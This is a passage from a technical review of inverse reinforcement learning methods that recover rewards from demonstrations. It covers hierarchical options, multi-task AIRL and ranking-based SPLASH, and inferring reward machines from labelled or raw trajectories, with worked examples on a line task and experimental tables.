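After each step, option ω continues with probability 1 − β_ω(s′), and its reward r_ω still applies. Otherwise, the higher policy draws a new option, whose reward takes over. The learner's current option is known, but the expert's demonstrations have no option labels. Venuto's master's thesis, *Robust Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Temporally Extended Actions* (2020), revises the method and infers these labels one step at a time. The algorithm multiplies each option's probability by the probability that its policy would take the expert's action, then rescales the results to sum to 1. It then accounts for the chance that the option stops before the next step.

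Suppose the red option goes left 90% of the time and always stops at 0.2, while the blue option goes right 90% of the time. Elsewhere, each stops with probability 0.1, and the higher policy picks either with equal probability. When the expert first moves left from 0.5, the probability that the red option is active is 90%. When the expert returns to 0.5 and goes right, the probability that the blue option is active is 99%. The two conflicting moves are therefore usually assigned to different discriminators.

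The convergence analysis in *oIRL* is less encouraging. It concludes that each r_ω(s) approaches r\*(s) + c_ω, where r\* is the same true reward for every option and c_ω is a constant. If so, the options are different ways of pursuing one reward, and r\* alone must explain the whole task. No reward based only on position can explain the red-then-blue path, so the guarantee covers only tasks that don't need separate rewards.

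The constants can also cause problems because nothing makes them equal. If one option gives 0.1 more reward per step than the others, an agent with γ = 0.99 can gain up to 10 in discounted return by never leaving it.

### Transfer tests with altered ants

The preprint and thesis versions of the work describe different experiments. The preprint runs the trained policy in a changed environment, which is a weak test of the reward. The thesis describes a proper transfer test, in which a new policy learns from the recovered reward. The expert was an intact simulated ant. In the changed environments, the ant had either legs twice as long or one shortened leg, and had to crawl, go through a maze, or push a block aside to reach a goal. Two further tests moved an opening or a blockade on a grid.

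| Test | AIRL | Two options | Four options | OptionGAN | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long legs, crawling | −11.6 | 7.4 | 11.0 | −13.3 | 142.9 |
| Short leg, crawling | 134.3 | 135.0 | 173.2 | 94.4 | 335.4 |
| Long legs, maze | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Short leg, maze | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| Long legs, pushing | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| Short leg, pushing | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
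| Grid with lava | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Grid maze | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

The gains are largest in the maze and pushing tasks, which have clear stages. However, the baseline AIRL scores on both crawling tasks and both grid tasks are identical to the last digit in the preprint and the thesis, although one transferred a policy and the other a reward. Some AIRL scores may therefore come from a different procedure than the one the thesis describes.

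Neither version combines a single reward with a policy made of persistent options. Without that ablation, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from having several rewards and how much from having several skills. Venuto also reports that the method needs far more training time and memory than AIRL.

### Skills shared between tasks

A robot that learns many tasks can practise the same skill in several of them. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Tamboli and colleagues, 2023) uses this overlap to learn from a mixed set of demonstrations with no labels for tasks or skills. Its method, MH-AIRL, learns one reward network that takes as input the state, action, previous option, new option and a task code C, which stays fixed throughout a run.

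The higher policy picks an option at every step but, unlike OptionGAN's gate, takes the previous option as input. On the red-then-blue path, it can choose differently at 0.5 depending on whether "left" or "right" was running, and the reward can favour switching options at 0.2.

Training alternates between two steps:

1. Two recurrent networks guess the task code and the sequence of options behind each demonstration.
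2. The discriminator, the policies and the two guessing networks learn from the demonstrations with these guesses filled in.

Further terms in the objective reward the learner when the guessing networks can recover its task code and options from its behaviour. Without these terms, the policies could ignore both.

Chen and colleagues tested this on tasks with stages. In one, a simulated ant had to pass through a corner on its way to a goal. In another, a kitchen robot had to complete four of seven subtasks in a given order. People provided the demonstrations for the kitchen task.

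| Method | Ant | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1593 | 400 |
| MH-AIRL | 1531 | 353 |
| GAIL in place of AIRL | 1065 | 212 |
| No task code | 534 | 84 |
| Option-GAIL, an earlier method with options | 383 | 205 |

Removing the task code lowered scores the most, because the learner then had to follow an average of all the tasks. Methods with a task code but no options also did worse than MH-AIRL, especially on these two tasks. All these scores come from policies trained alongside the reward, so they do not show whether the reward could be used to train a new policy.

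*Learning Multi-Task Transferable Rewards via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a similar design, in which a network labels the expert's steps with sub-tasks and the discriminator has a separate shaping term. Its reward and MH-AIRL's both depend on the action as well as the state and sub-task, so neither has the guarantee that AIRL's theorem gives for state-only rewards.

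### What the options stand for

The options in these experiments are rarely sub-goals. With two options on Hopper, a one-legged robot, the first covers rolling the foot on landing and folding it before flight, and the second covers the end of take-off and the motionless part of the flight. Each option combines two separate phases of the hop, and neither is defined by reaching a particular state. In the gravity experiment, the gate assigned most states from the 0.75-gravity demonstrations to one option and most from the 1.25-gravity demonstrations to another, so options can also reflect where the data came from.

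Chen and colleagues learned options that are closer to reusable skills. They trained MH-AIRL on 100 goal locations, with an expert that moved only horizontally or vertically, and it learned four options, one for each direction. But a direction is not a sub-goal either. On the line, nothing in an option for "left" would make the agent stop at red, so the switching rule would have to include red's location.

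The designer sets the maximum number of options in all three methods. OptionGAN can leave some unused, depending on the strength of a penalty for uneven use. With a strong penalty on Hopper, each of the four options accounted for between 21% and 27% of use. With a weak penalty, two went unused, the other two accounted for 62% and 38%, and performance improved. On HalfCheetah, only one went unused. In Venuto's transfer tests, four options usually did better than two, but not in the maze with the long-legged ant. These results don't establish how many parts the expert's task has.

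### Letting people choose the options

The designer can also define the options by hand. Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) did this in *SPLASH!* for a game of capture the flag between teams of two boats. They programmed seven options, including "attack", "guard" and "retreat", and a person played 50 games by pressing a key for each option.

This made the demonstrations much easier to copy. A policy cloned from the option choices won 99 of 100 games against a standard opponent, while a policy with the same architecture cloned from the low-level steering commands in the same demonstrations won two.

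SPLASH then learns a reward from imperfect play, without assuming that any demonstration is optimal. It runs the cloned policy with random choices of option mixed in at rates from 50% to 100%, and assumes that more randomness means worse play. It discards any pair of games whose ranking contradicts the score or the result. The reward R(s) then has to give the better game j a higher total than the worse game i, under the model

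P(j is better than i) = exp(ΣR_j) / (exp(ΣR_i) + exp(ΣR_j)).

For example, totals of 3 and 2 give a probability of 73%. Additional terms make the reward change smoothly and end higher than it started in a win and lower in a loss.

The resulting reward followed the true score more closely than the reward from D-REX, an earlier method that also ranks runs by noise. Removing the pruning of pairs, the win-and-loss term or the smoothing made the reward noisier. But SPLASH learns a single reward for the whole game, not one for each option. That reward can track progress without extra memory because the state already includes the number of captures by each team.

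Crowley and colleagues used the cloned policy in their three games with real boats on the Charles River. The boats won one game, lost one and drew one. The researchers did not train a policy on the learned reward.

### Several experts with different aims

A set of demonstrations may contain several skills because each expert switches between them or because different experts have different aims. In the second case, the aim stays the same throughout each trajectory, so the observer can group whole trajectories by aim and then learn an ordinary reward for each group.

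*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) groups trajectories before learning any reward. Its method, CoMI-IRL, uses a transformer to turn each trajectory into a vector. Contrastive training passes the same trajectory through the network twice, with different units randomly switched off, then moves the two resulting vectors closer together and away from those of other trajectories. It also moves the vectors of short segments towards that of the whole trajectory. The algorithm then links similar trajectories in a graph, finds clusters without a preset number, and runs AIRL or GAIL on each cluster.

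The segment term makes CoMI-IRL unsuitable for finding skills within a trajectory. On the red-then-blue path, this term would train the network to treat the moves to red and to blue as alike because they come from the same trajectory.

On a Reacher arm with six possible goals, CoMI-IRL found 12 clusters, two for each goal. In one the elbow bent up, and in the other it bent down. The clusters scored 0.84 out of 1 for agreement with the six goals, the same score as a perfect grouping by goal with each group then split in half. Ess-InfoGAIL, a method that needs the number of goals and a few labelled examples, scored 0.68 even with the correct number.

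The true reward depends only on the fingertip's distance from the goal, so the elbow should not matter. Mone and colleagues measured the learned rewards' EPIC distance from the true one, √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two after removing potential shaping. The average distance for a single cluster's reward was 0.71, which means no correlation. Taking the larger of the two rewards for each goal reduced the average distance to 0.54, compared with 0.62 for Ess-InfoGAIL with the correct number of goals.

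Clusters based on behaviour therefore reflect both how the experts move and what they want, and the learned rewards mix the two. Taking the maximum partly corrects this, but the observer has to know which clusters share a goal, which the clustering does not show.

### Rearranging the learned rewards

Suppose an observer has learned one reward for moving to red and another for moving to blue, and wants a robot to touch blue first. The option rewards do not specify an order, because the termination functions and the higher policy set it, and these are part of the learned policy rather than the reward. If a new higher policy only maximises the running option's reward, the arbitrary constants in oIRL's rewards could determine what it does.

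None of these papers trained a policy on learned option rewards in a new order. The closest experiment is by Chen and colleagues, who reused the skills of a simulated point robot in two new mazes. The skills made learning much faster, but the experimenters supplied the reward for reaching the goal.

The kitchen experiment shows another obstacle. The robot learned to do subtasks in 24 different orders. Each order has its own code, which the reward takes as an input. A new order has no code, even if it uses only subtasks that the robot can already do.

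## Inferring the task's automaton first and its rewards second

The learned skills could follow one another in the right order, but that order was encoded in their switching rules rather than their rewards. A *reward machine* is a small automaton that encodes the order in the reward itself by tracking progress through the task and supplying a different reward at each point. SMIRL (structural motif-conditioned IRL), by Saqur and colleagues, infers the automaton from demonstrations and then learns the rewards.

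### Labels, nodes and the paired state

A reward machine works with a short list of *propositions* rather than joint angles or coordinates. A proposition is a statement that is true or false at each step, such as "the fingertip is touching red". The labelling function L returns the set of propositions that are true. On the line from the earlier example, L returns {red} within 0.03 of 0.2, {blue} within 0.03 of 0.8, and the empty set, written "none" here, everywhere else.

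Toro Icarte and colleagues define a reward machine as a finite set of nodes, a starting node, possibly some final nodes, and two functions. The function δ_u(u, l) gives the next node when the machine is at node u and receives label l, and δ_r(u) gives the reward function that applies at node u. Two nodes and a final node are enough to represent the task "red, then blue".

| Node | Label "none" | Label "red" | Label "blue" |
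|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (red not yet touched) | Stay, reward 0 | Go to node 1, reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 |
| 1 (red touched) | Stay, reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 | End, reward 1 |

The agent now chooses its action based on the pair (s, u). When action a takes the environment from s to s′, the machine moves from u to the node δ_u(u, L(s, a, s′)). The probability of reaching (s′, u′) is therefore p(s′|s, a) if u′ is that node, and 0 otherwise. This probability and the reward depend only on the current pair, the action and the next state, so the task over pairs is an ordinary Markov decision process. In this example, the node is the memory bit m.

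Alternatives and conditions require only different transitions. If red and green both lead from node 0 to node 1, the machine rewards touching either of them and then blue, which HIRL's ordered list of sub-goals could not express. A "cancel" label can lead to a node where the machine rewards touching red instead of blue. Transitions can also lead back to an earlier node, so the machine can describe a patrol that never ends. But a finite automaton cannot count without limit, so no reward machine can base an agent's reward on how many times it has visited a place.

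### Searching for the automaton

SMIRL requires demonstrations, a labelling function and an upper limit on the number of nodes. It converts each demonstration into a sequence of labels, then searches for the automaton that best predicts the next label. This criterion comes from Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Machines*, who devised it for agents that cannot observe the whole state of their environment. Let N(u, l) be the set of labels that ever come next in the data when the automaton is at node u and the current label is l. The search minimises

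Σₜ log |N(uₜ, lₜ)|,

summed over all steps of all demonstrations. A step costs nothing if only one label ever follows that node and label, and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 if three different labels do.

The red-then-blue demonstration produces the labels none, none, red, none, none, none, blue. With a single node, "none" is followed by none, red or blue, so each of the five steps labelled "none" contributes ln 3, and the total is 5 ln 3 ≈ 5.49. With two nodes and a switch at red, "none" is followed by none or red at node 0, and by none or blue at node 1. Each of the five steps then contributes ln 2, and the total falls to about 3.47.

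A two-node automaton that alternates between its nodes at every step can score slightly better than that, though. It scores 3 ln 3 ≈ 3.30 because at one of its nodes "none" is always followed by "none". It is useless for this task because the expert is at 0.5 in the first and fifth positions of the path, which both fall at the same node, but moves left the first time and right the second. With five nodes, an automaton can count the unlabelled steps and reduce the score to zero.

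More varied demonstrations help. If the observer adds one that starts at 0.35, the alternating automaton scores 9.89 and the one that switches at red scores 6.24. Toro Icarte and colleagues also offer an optional remedy. They delete consecutive repeats of a label and require that a label that leads into a node cannot then lead out of it. That requirement rules out both the alternating automaton and the step counter. Leaving aside a detail about the first label, the demonstration shrinks to none, red, none, blue. A single node then scores 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39, and the automaton that switches at red scores zero. The remedy assumes that how long a label lasts carries no information.

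SMIRL looks for the automaton using *tabu search*, which starts from a random automaton, scores every automaton that differs from it in one transition, and moves to the best one that is not on a list of recent visits. The list keeps the search moving when all the neighbours are worse. On 120 test problems, Toro Icarte and colleagues later got better results from a simpler search that restarts from a random automaton whenever it gets stuck. It reached the best score on 85 problems, compared with 28 for tabu search, although tabu search's average score was only about 1% worse.

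### One set of weights for each node

Once SMIRL has an automaton, it adds the current node to every step of the demonstrations and runs maximum-entropy IRL on the state-node pairs. As usual, the gradient raises the reward where the expert spends more time than the learner, but the algorithm counts visits to each pair instead of each state.

In the experiments, the reward at node u is w_u · L(o), where L(o) is a list of zeros and ones with an entry for each proposition, and w_u is that node's list of weights. Suppose the four weights on the line all start at zero and the learner goes straight to blue, touching it at node 0. The expert touches red, which moves the automaton to node 1, and then touches blue there. After one gradient step of size 1, red and blue at node 1 each have a weight of 1, and blue at node 0 has a weight of −1. The reward now penalises touching blue before red and favours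 touching it afterwards, which a single reward for position cannot do.

Fitting so few weights takes little data, but the reward leaves out anything without a label. It cannot include Reacher's torque penalty or a preference for avoiding an unlabelled obstacle. The reward is also zero wherever no label holds, so the learner gets no guidance between balls and has to find each one by exploring.

### Results on a grid and on the arm

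Saqur and colleagues first tested SMIRL in an office gridworld with 108 cells. The agent had to deliver coffee, mail or both to an office, or patrol four locations in order. The baselines were maximum-entropy IRL and apprenticeship learning, an older method that matches the expert's feature totals. All three methods learned to reach a single location, but only SMIRL learned the four multi-stage tasks.

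For the task of delivering both coffee and mail, the learned automaton had six nodes, though four were enough. One of the unnecessary transitions was there because the expert happened to pass through a marked location, D, on its way to the coffee. The agent could still complete the task, but anyone who read the automaton as a description of the expert's goals would wrongly conclude that D mattered.

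Saqur and colleagues ran the continuous experiment on the Reacher arm with four coloured balls. A ball counted as touched when the fingertip came within 0.02 of it. The OR task required touching red or green, then blue. The IF task required touching blue, or red if a random cancel event occurred, and the sequential task required touching all four balls in a fixed order. The composite task was a nested combination of these forms.

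Saqur and colleagues trained each method on 16 expert trajectories with three random seeds and scored the resulting policies by the true reward. They compared SMIRL with f-IRL, the main baseline, which matches the expert's distribution over states, and with maximum-entropy IRL. On the first three tasks, SMIRL learned to complete the whole task, while the baselines levelled off at the partial reward for reaching the last ball.

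SMIRL did worse than the baselines on the composite task, and its search did not find the ideal seven-node automaton. Saqur and colleagues say that more training would not have helped, since the rewards were attached to the wrong structure. This failure is unsurprising given the size of the search space. There are five propositions (four colours and "cancel"), and if the fingertip never touches two balls at once, at most ten combinations of them can occur. A three-node automaton, the ideal size for the OR task, then has up to 3³⁰ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁴ possible sets of transitions, and a seven-node automaton has up to 7⁷⁰ ≈ 10⁵⁹.

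The three successes came under favourable conditions. The simulator supplied exact distances to the balls, so the labels were never wrong. The experts had been trained with the ideal reward structure for each task, so their behaviour was certain to have the kind of structure SMIRL is meant to infer. A person guiding a real arm, by contrast, would make detours and near misses.

The comparison is also uneven because the baselines had no memory. It shows that these tasks need memory, but not how good SMIRL's memory is. Running f-IRL on states paired with the ideal automaton would have separated errors in the automaton from errors in the rewards.

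Saqur and colleagues describe the arm experiment as a test in a "modified continuous domain", where the modification is the added balls and new tasks. They did not test transfer, which would require learning a reward on one arm and using it to train a new policy on another. In principle, this form of reward should transfer well because it depends only on labels and nodes. If an engineer lengthens a link and the labelling function still detects contact with red correctly, the automaton and its weights keep their meaning.

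### What the search gains and loses by using labels

Labels make the search possible for a continuous arm because the algorithm that looks for the automaton works with them instead of angles, velocities or torques. A seven-jointed arm that touches the same four balls produces the same kinds of label sequence as Reacher, so the number of candidate automata does not change. Scoring a candidate only requires counting which labels follow which, without training a policy.

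The first limitation is that the automaton can only represent what somebody chose to label. If the expert also has to pass through a green target and "green" is not a proposition, no amount of data will produce a node for it. Toro Icarte and colleagues give a less obvious example, in which an unseen force pushes an agent away from a cookie and a button turns the force off. Pressing the button changes how well the actions work, but the same labels can still follow, so an extra node would not improve the score. Predicting labels well is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an automaton to be the right one.

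The score is also sensitive to rare events, because it counts the different labels that follow without weighting them by frequency. If one demonstrator in a hundred touches blue before reaching red, the penalty for every unlabelled step at node 0 rises from ln 2 to ln 3. Toro Icarte and colleagues list noisy labels among the problems they have not solved.

A deeper difficulty is that SMIRL applies the criterion to a different kind of data. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the right automaton achieves the best score if the agent that collected the data sometimes tried every action in every situation. Expert demonstrations do not meet this condition, and meeting it would not help. In the original work, agents needed memory because part of their surroundings was hidden, such as a cookie in another room, and random exploration was enough to reveal this need. The Reacher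 arm has nothing like that to remember. If it moved at random, any ball could follow any other, and extra nodes would hardly improve the predictions. The labels are predictable only because the expert pursues a goal, and the search cannot distinguish the expert's goals from its habits, which is why the gridworld automaton includes D.

In *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025) infer separate automata for the two kinds of memory, one to predict rewards and the other to predict what the agent will observe next. Their algorithm is up to a thousand times faster than earlier ones. However, it learns the reward automaton from recorded rewards, which demonstrations do not contain, and they tested it on small simulated grids.

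### Using the expert's actions, or its answers

The alternating automaton scored well because the criterion doesn't take the expert's actions into account. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer the automaton and its rewards together, and judge each candidate by how well it explains the expert's actions. They use the same model of a noisy expert as Michini and How, and compute the Q-values under the candidate reward machine. The alternating automaton would do badly on this test, since the expert moves both left and right from the same pair of position and node.

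Their algorithm, simulated annealing, changes a few transitions and rewards at random. It always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a worse candidate, though less often as the search goes on. A prior favours automata that mostly stay in the same state and give no reward. One of the three gridworlds was an office with two coffee machines, where delivering strong coffee earned a reward of 2 and weak coffee earned 1. The noisy expert averaged 1.37 per episode, and an agent trained on the inferred reward machine averaged 2.0.

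This approach uses the evidence better, but it has to compute Q-values for every candidate. The two-coffee task took 10,000 candidates in each run. That is feasible on a small grid, but on a robot arm each candidate would need its own round of reinforcement learning. Topper and colleagues also supply the labels, the number of nodes and the list of possible reward values.

Another way to rule out wrong automata is to ask the demonstrator. *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses L\*, an established procedure for learning automata, to choose which sequences of sub-goals to ask about. The demonstrator carries out each sequence, and the environment indicates whether it completed the task. A neural network then learns a reward for each pair of state and automaton node. If the resulting policy fails too often, the algorithm uses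 a sequence that exposes the error to start another round of questions.

Memarian and colleagues also compared their method with IRL given extra memory bits, a baseline missing from SMIRL's experiments. On navigation tasks with repeated sub-goals and a long required order, their method completed the task at least nine times as often as either that baseline or memoryless IRL. So on complicated tasks, the right automaton helps considerably more than generic memory. But their method also receives a yes-or-no report on success, which is information about the reward that ordinary IRL does without.

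### Reward machines built from robot demonstrations

In *Disentangled Planning and Control in Vision Based Robotics via Reward Machines*, Camacho, Varley and colleagues (2020) built reward machines from demonstrations of block-moving tasks. They used a simulated UR5 arm and hand-programmed detectors, such as one for whether the gripper holds a block. Their automata are simpler than SMIRL's. Every combination of detector outputs in the demonstrations becomes a node, and two nodes are connected if one directly follows the other.

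The robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, plus a shaping term based on the potential γᵈ, where d is the number of transitions left to the goal. These rewards were not inferred. With γ = 0.9, a node two transitions from the goal has a potential of 0.81, and a node one transition away has 0.9. Moving from the first to the second gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0. Staying put gives 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 ≈ −0.08, so the robot receives a small penalty for every step that brings it no closer to the goal.

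The node also helped when it contained no new information. In the simplest task, stacking two red blocks, the camera image alone shows whether the robot should pick up a block or put one down. A standard learner still failed to separate the two cases, although the same network could easily learn to classify the images. A learner that had the shaped reward but not the node needed 1,500 batches of training to reach an acceptable success rate. Adding the node to its input cut this to 200. Some of the advantage of a method like SMIRL may likewise come from making the policy easier to train rather than from a more accurate reward.

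Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, removed the need for hand-made detectors. Their method works from video in four steps:

1. Convert each frame into a list of features with an image network that has already been trained on ordinary photographs.
2. Group similar frames. Dense groups become sub-goals, on the assumption that experts spend more time at sub-goals than elsewhere.
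3. Choose the most typical frame of each group as its *prototype*, and define a proposition that is true when the current frame is close enough to it.
4. Make each prototype a node, and connect the nodes in the orders that the demonstrations contain.

They tested this on five tasks in which a simulated Panda arm stacked or placed two or three blocks. One to six demonstrations per task were enough to recover the correct automaton every time. Agents trained on these automata placed the blocks about as accurately as agents that had the true automaton and exact block positions, but earned less reward on the task of stacking three blocks. Occasionally the image features failed to match a prototype even though the blocks were in the right place, and the robot then stayed at the same node until the episode ended.

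A script generated the demonstrations, and Baert and colleagues tuned the grouping and matching thresholds separately for each task. As in Camacho and colleagues' work, the reward is a fixed formula, each action picks up or puts down a block at chosen pixels, and torque control is not learned.

Neither system has the memory that red-then-blue requires. In both, the node depends only on the current or most recent arrangement of the blocks. If a task required arrangements A, B, A and C in that order, both visits to A would lead to the same node. The automaton would then allow the robot to go straight from A to C, and the shaped reward would encourage it to skip B. Camacho and colleagues state that their construction assumes a Markovian task. Baert and colleagues' rule for finding sub-goals would also fail on the line, where the expert visits 0.35 and 0.5 twice but each target only once. Among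 these methods, only SMIRL infers both a memory and the rewards attached to it for an arm with continuous torques.

### Learning the labels from behaviour

In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) learn the labelling function and the automaton together from the expert's choices, so the labels need not come from a designer or from the appearance of the scene. As in the clash at 0.5, if two histories end in the same state but the expert then acts differently, they must lead to different nodes. The algorithm collects such pairs and passes them to a logic solver, which looks for a labelling function and an automaton that send the two histories in every pair to different nodes. A further step recovers the rewards with the labels and nodes fixed.

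In a 4 × 4 grid where a robot patrolled four rooms in order, this method recovered the rooms and the automaton correctly, apart from their names. But histories of up to nine steps already produced 414 million clashing pairs, which took up almost 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues therefore added a version that queries the expert's behaviour only after the histories that most evenly divide the remaining candidates. It reached the same answer with about 292,000 pairs in half the time. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), by the same researchers, covers the case where the labels are known. Both papers address when the data are sufficient to determine the automaton.

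The method assumes a finite set of states and full knowledge of how the expert acts after each history. A robot arm with continuous states rarely returns to exactly the same state, so the observer would have to decide how close two states must be before a difference in action counts as a clash. Shehab and colleagues leave extending the method to richer robotic settings as an open problem, and suggest learning the labels from the features of pre-trained models.

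## Which automata behaviour can and cannot reveal

SMIRL's search can pick the wrong automaton because it ignores the expert's actions. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) shows exactly how much of a reward machine those actions determine in environments with finitely many states, when the observer sees the labels but neither the rewards nor the nodes.

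### What the expert does after each history

The expert knows its current node u and follows a policy π(a|s, u). The observer sees only the state and the history of labels so far, σ. Since the machine turns each history into a node, which we can write δ\*(σ), the observer can still describe the expert's behaviour without knowing the machine. The *prefix tree policy* gives the expert's action probabilities in every state s after every history of labels that can lead there:

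π_PTP(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, δ\*(σ)).

On the red-then-blue line, the expert goes left from 0.5 after the history "none" and right from 0.5 after "none, none, red, none, none". If both histories ended at the same node, the formula would give the same action probabilities for both. So two histories that lead to different action probabilities in the same state must end at different nodes.

The reverse does not hold, because an expert may behave identically at two different nodes. Shehab and colleagues therefore call two reward machines *policy-equivalent* in a given environment if their optimal experts have the same prefix tree policy. No amount of expert behaviour in that environment can distinguish such machines. If the machines have only one node, this is the ambiguity of ordinary IRL, which includes potential shaping. With more nodes, the structure of the machine can be ambiguous too.

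The theory assumes a maximum-entropy expert, which takes every action at least occasionally. In principle, the observer therefore eventually sees every history the environment allows.

### Turning clashes into a machine

A satisfiability solver is a program that takes a list of true-or-false unknowns and a set of rules, and either finds values that obey every rule or proves that none exist. Here there is one unknown for each statement of the form "label k moves the machine from node i to node j". Four nodes and four labels give 64 unknowns. The rules are:

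1. From each node, each label leads to exactly one node.
2. If two histories clash, meaning that the expert acts differently after them in the same state, they end at different nodes.
3. A label that leads into a node cannot lead out of it. This is the same optional requirement that Toro Icarte and colleagues use.

The solver starts with one node and adds another whenever no machine fits, so the first machine it finds is as small as possible.

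On the line, one node is not enough because the two histories at 0.5 clash. With two nodes, rule 3 allows "none" either to leave the machine where it is or to send it to the same node from anywhere. Sending it to the same node fails because both clashing histories end in "none" and would end at that node. So "none" must leave the machine where it is, and "red" must move it from the first node to the second. The clash also rules out the alternating automaton that scored well under SMIRL's criterion.

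The demonstration never shows the expert touching blue before red, so the solver may let blue move the machine to the second node, just as red does. A demonstration that starts on blue would rule this out. In it, the expert would go left from 0.65 after "blue, none", whereas in the original demonstration it goes right from 0.65 after touching red. Because the expert moves differently from the same position, the two histories must lead to different nodes, so blue cannot lead to the second node.

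Once the solver has found the transitions, ordinary IRL on state-node pairs infers the rewards. Only the IRL step uses the dynamics or assumes that the expert is optimal. The solver works for any behaviour that depends on a finite memory of labels, including a demonstrator's habits.

### How long the histories must be

Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length |S| × u_max² are enough to find a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one. Here |S| is the number of states and u_max is an upper limit on the number of nodes.

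The proof works by shortening histories. Suppose a candidate machine sends every pair of clashing histories up to that length to different nodes, but sends two longer clashing histories to the same node. If the true machine and the candidate run side by side along one of these histories, each step has a state, a node of the true machine and a node of the candidate. There are at most |S| × u_max² such combinations, so a longer history must repeat one. Cutting out the steps between the two occurrences leaves a shorter history that ends in the same state and at the same two nodes. Enough cuts bring both histories within the limit. The expert still acts differently after them, but the candidate still sends them to the same node, which contradicts the assumption.

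For patrolling four rooms on a grid of 16 cells, the machine has four nodes, so the bound is 16 × 4² = 256, but length 6 was enough in practice. Six machines fitted, all of them the true machine with its three non-starting nodes named in different orders. Ignoring repeated labels, which Rule 3 allows, also cut the number of clashing pairs from 168,341 to 7,264 and the solver's time from 7.0 seconds to 0.8.

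The bound is a poor guide to the history length an observer will need. When Shehab and colleagues used a smaller grid of nine cells with a hallway between the rooms, the bound fell to 144, but they used histories of length 9. The robot now had to cross the hallway, so the shortest history that reached the last node grew from three labels to five.

### Success and failure can look the same

In another test, a robot moves three coloured blocks among three piles. It has to build one arrangement and then a second without passing through a "bad" arrangement. The true machine has four nodes. Completing the task leads to a success node that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. Passing through the bad arrangement gives a reward of 0.2 once and leads to a failure node that gives none.

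At both the success and failure nodes, nothing the robot does affects its reward, so a maximum-entropy expert moves blocks at random. Because it behaves the same way at both, its behaviour cannot show which of the two nodes a history reached.

With a limit of three nodes and histories of length 8, the solver found only one machine, apart from renaming, and it merges success and failure. With a limit of four, more than 1,000 machines fitted. Three nodes already explain the behaviour, so the observations place very few restrictions on the fourth. For instance, the machine might never reach the fourth node, and the transitions out of it could then be almost arbitrary. Longer histories cannot single out the four-node machine, because success and failure produce no clash at any length, although Shehab and colleagues take the large number of machines as a sign that longer histories are needed to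 recover it.

The three-node machine can still reward the two outcomes differently on arrival. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 per step forever is worth 100, so the three-node machine can give a reward of about 100 when the robot completes the second arrangement, 0.2 when it reaches the bad one, and nothing afterwards. This is potential shaping applied to nodes. It makes no difference to the expert here, but the two machines would assign different values to success in a new task with a time limit.

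### Estimating action probabilities from demonstrations

So far the observer has known the expert's exact action probabilities. With real demonstrations, the observer has to estimate them by counting, and two histories will nearly always give slightly different counts even if they end at the same node. Shehab and colleagues therefore accept a clash only if it is unlikely to be an accident. For each history, they bound the chance of a misleading estimate by

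(2^|A| − 2) · exp(−nε²/2),

where |A| is the number of actions, n is the number of visits to the state after that history, and ε is half the total difference between the two sets of estimated probabilities. They accept the clash if the two bounds add up to no more than a chosen α.

On the line, the expert has two actions and always goes left on its first visit to 0.5 and right on its second. This is the clearest difference possible (ε = 1), but an observer with α = 0.05 still needs nine demonstrations before accepting that the behaviour on the two visits conflicts.

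Some false clashes will remain, and a single one can leave the solver with no machine that fits. A variant called weighted MAX-SAT strictly enforces the rules about the machine's form but treats the clashes as preferences and satisfies as many as it can.

In a simpler block-stacking task with three arrangements to build in order, 1,000 simulated demonstrations left 24 possible machines and 5,000 left four. A million left only the true machine, in two versions that differ only in how the states are named. In the task with the bad arrangement, a million demonstrations were still not enough to tell whether passing through it ends the task or changes nothing. The expert moves at random after the bad arrangement, so it seldom produces the histories that would distinguish the two possibilities.

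Shehab and colleagues also applied the method to 200 short recordings of thirsty mice in a labyrinth with 127 locations. Only one machine with at most two nodes fitted the recordings. In it, a mouse heads for water first and then explores or goes home. A clear result about what behaviour depends on does not guarantee a good reward, and here the inferred rewards explained the behaviour poorly. The policy implied by those rewards differed from the estimated policy by 2.66, compared with 2.97 for a policy that moves at random.

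### The Reacher arm, divided into cells

The theorem does not extend to continuous states. The bound is infinite, and the proof fails because a path that never revisits a state has no loops to cut out.

Shehab and colleagues ran a test on the Reacher arm, which has to touch a blue, a yellow and a red target in that order. They made the problem finite by dividing each joint angle into steps of 10° and each angular velocity into steps of 0.25 radians per second, which gives 17.4 million states, and by allowing 25 combinations of torques. They then generated a million trajectories of 160 steps each.

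At α = 0.001, there were 1,472 clashes, of which 1.9% were false. The ordinary solver found no machine that satisfied them all. MAX-SAT found two machines, not counting renamed copies. Using the true machine to remove the false clashes gave the same two, so the remaining ambiguity came from missing evidence, not errors. The result includes the machines' transitions but not their reward values.

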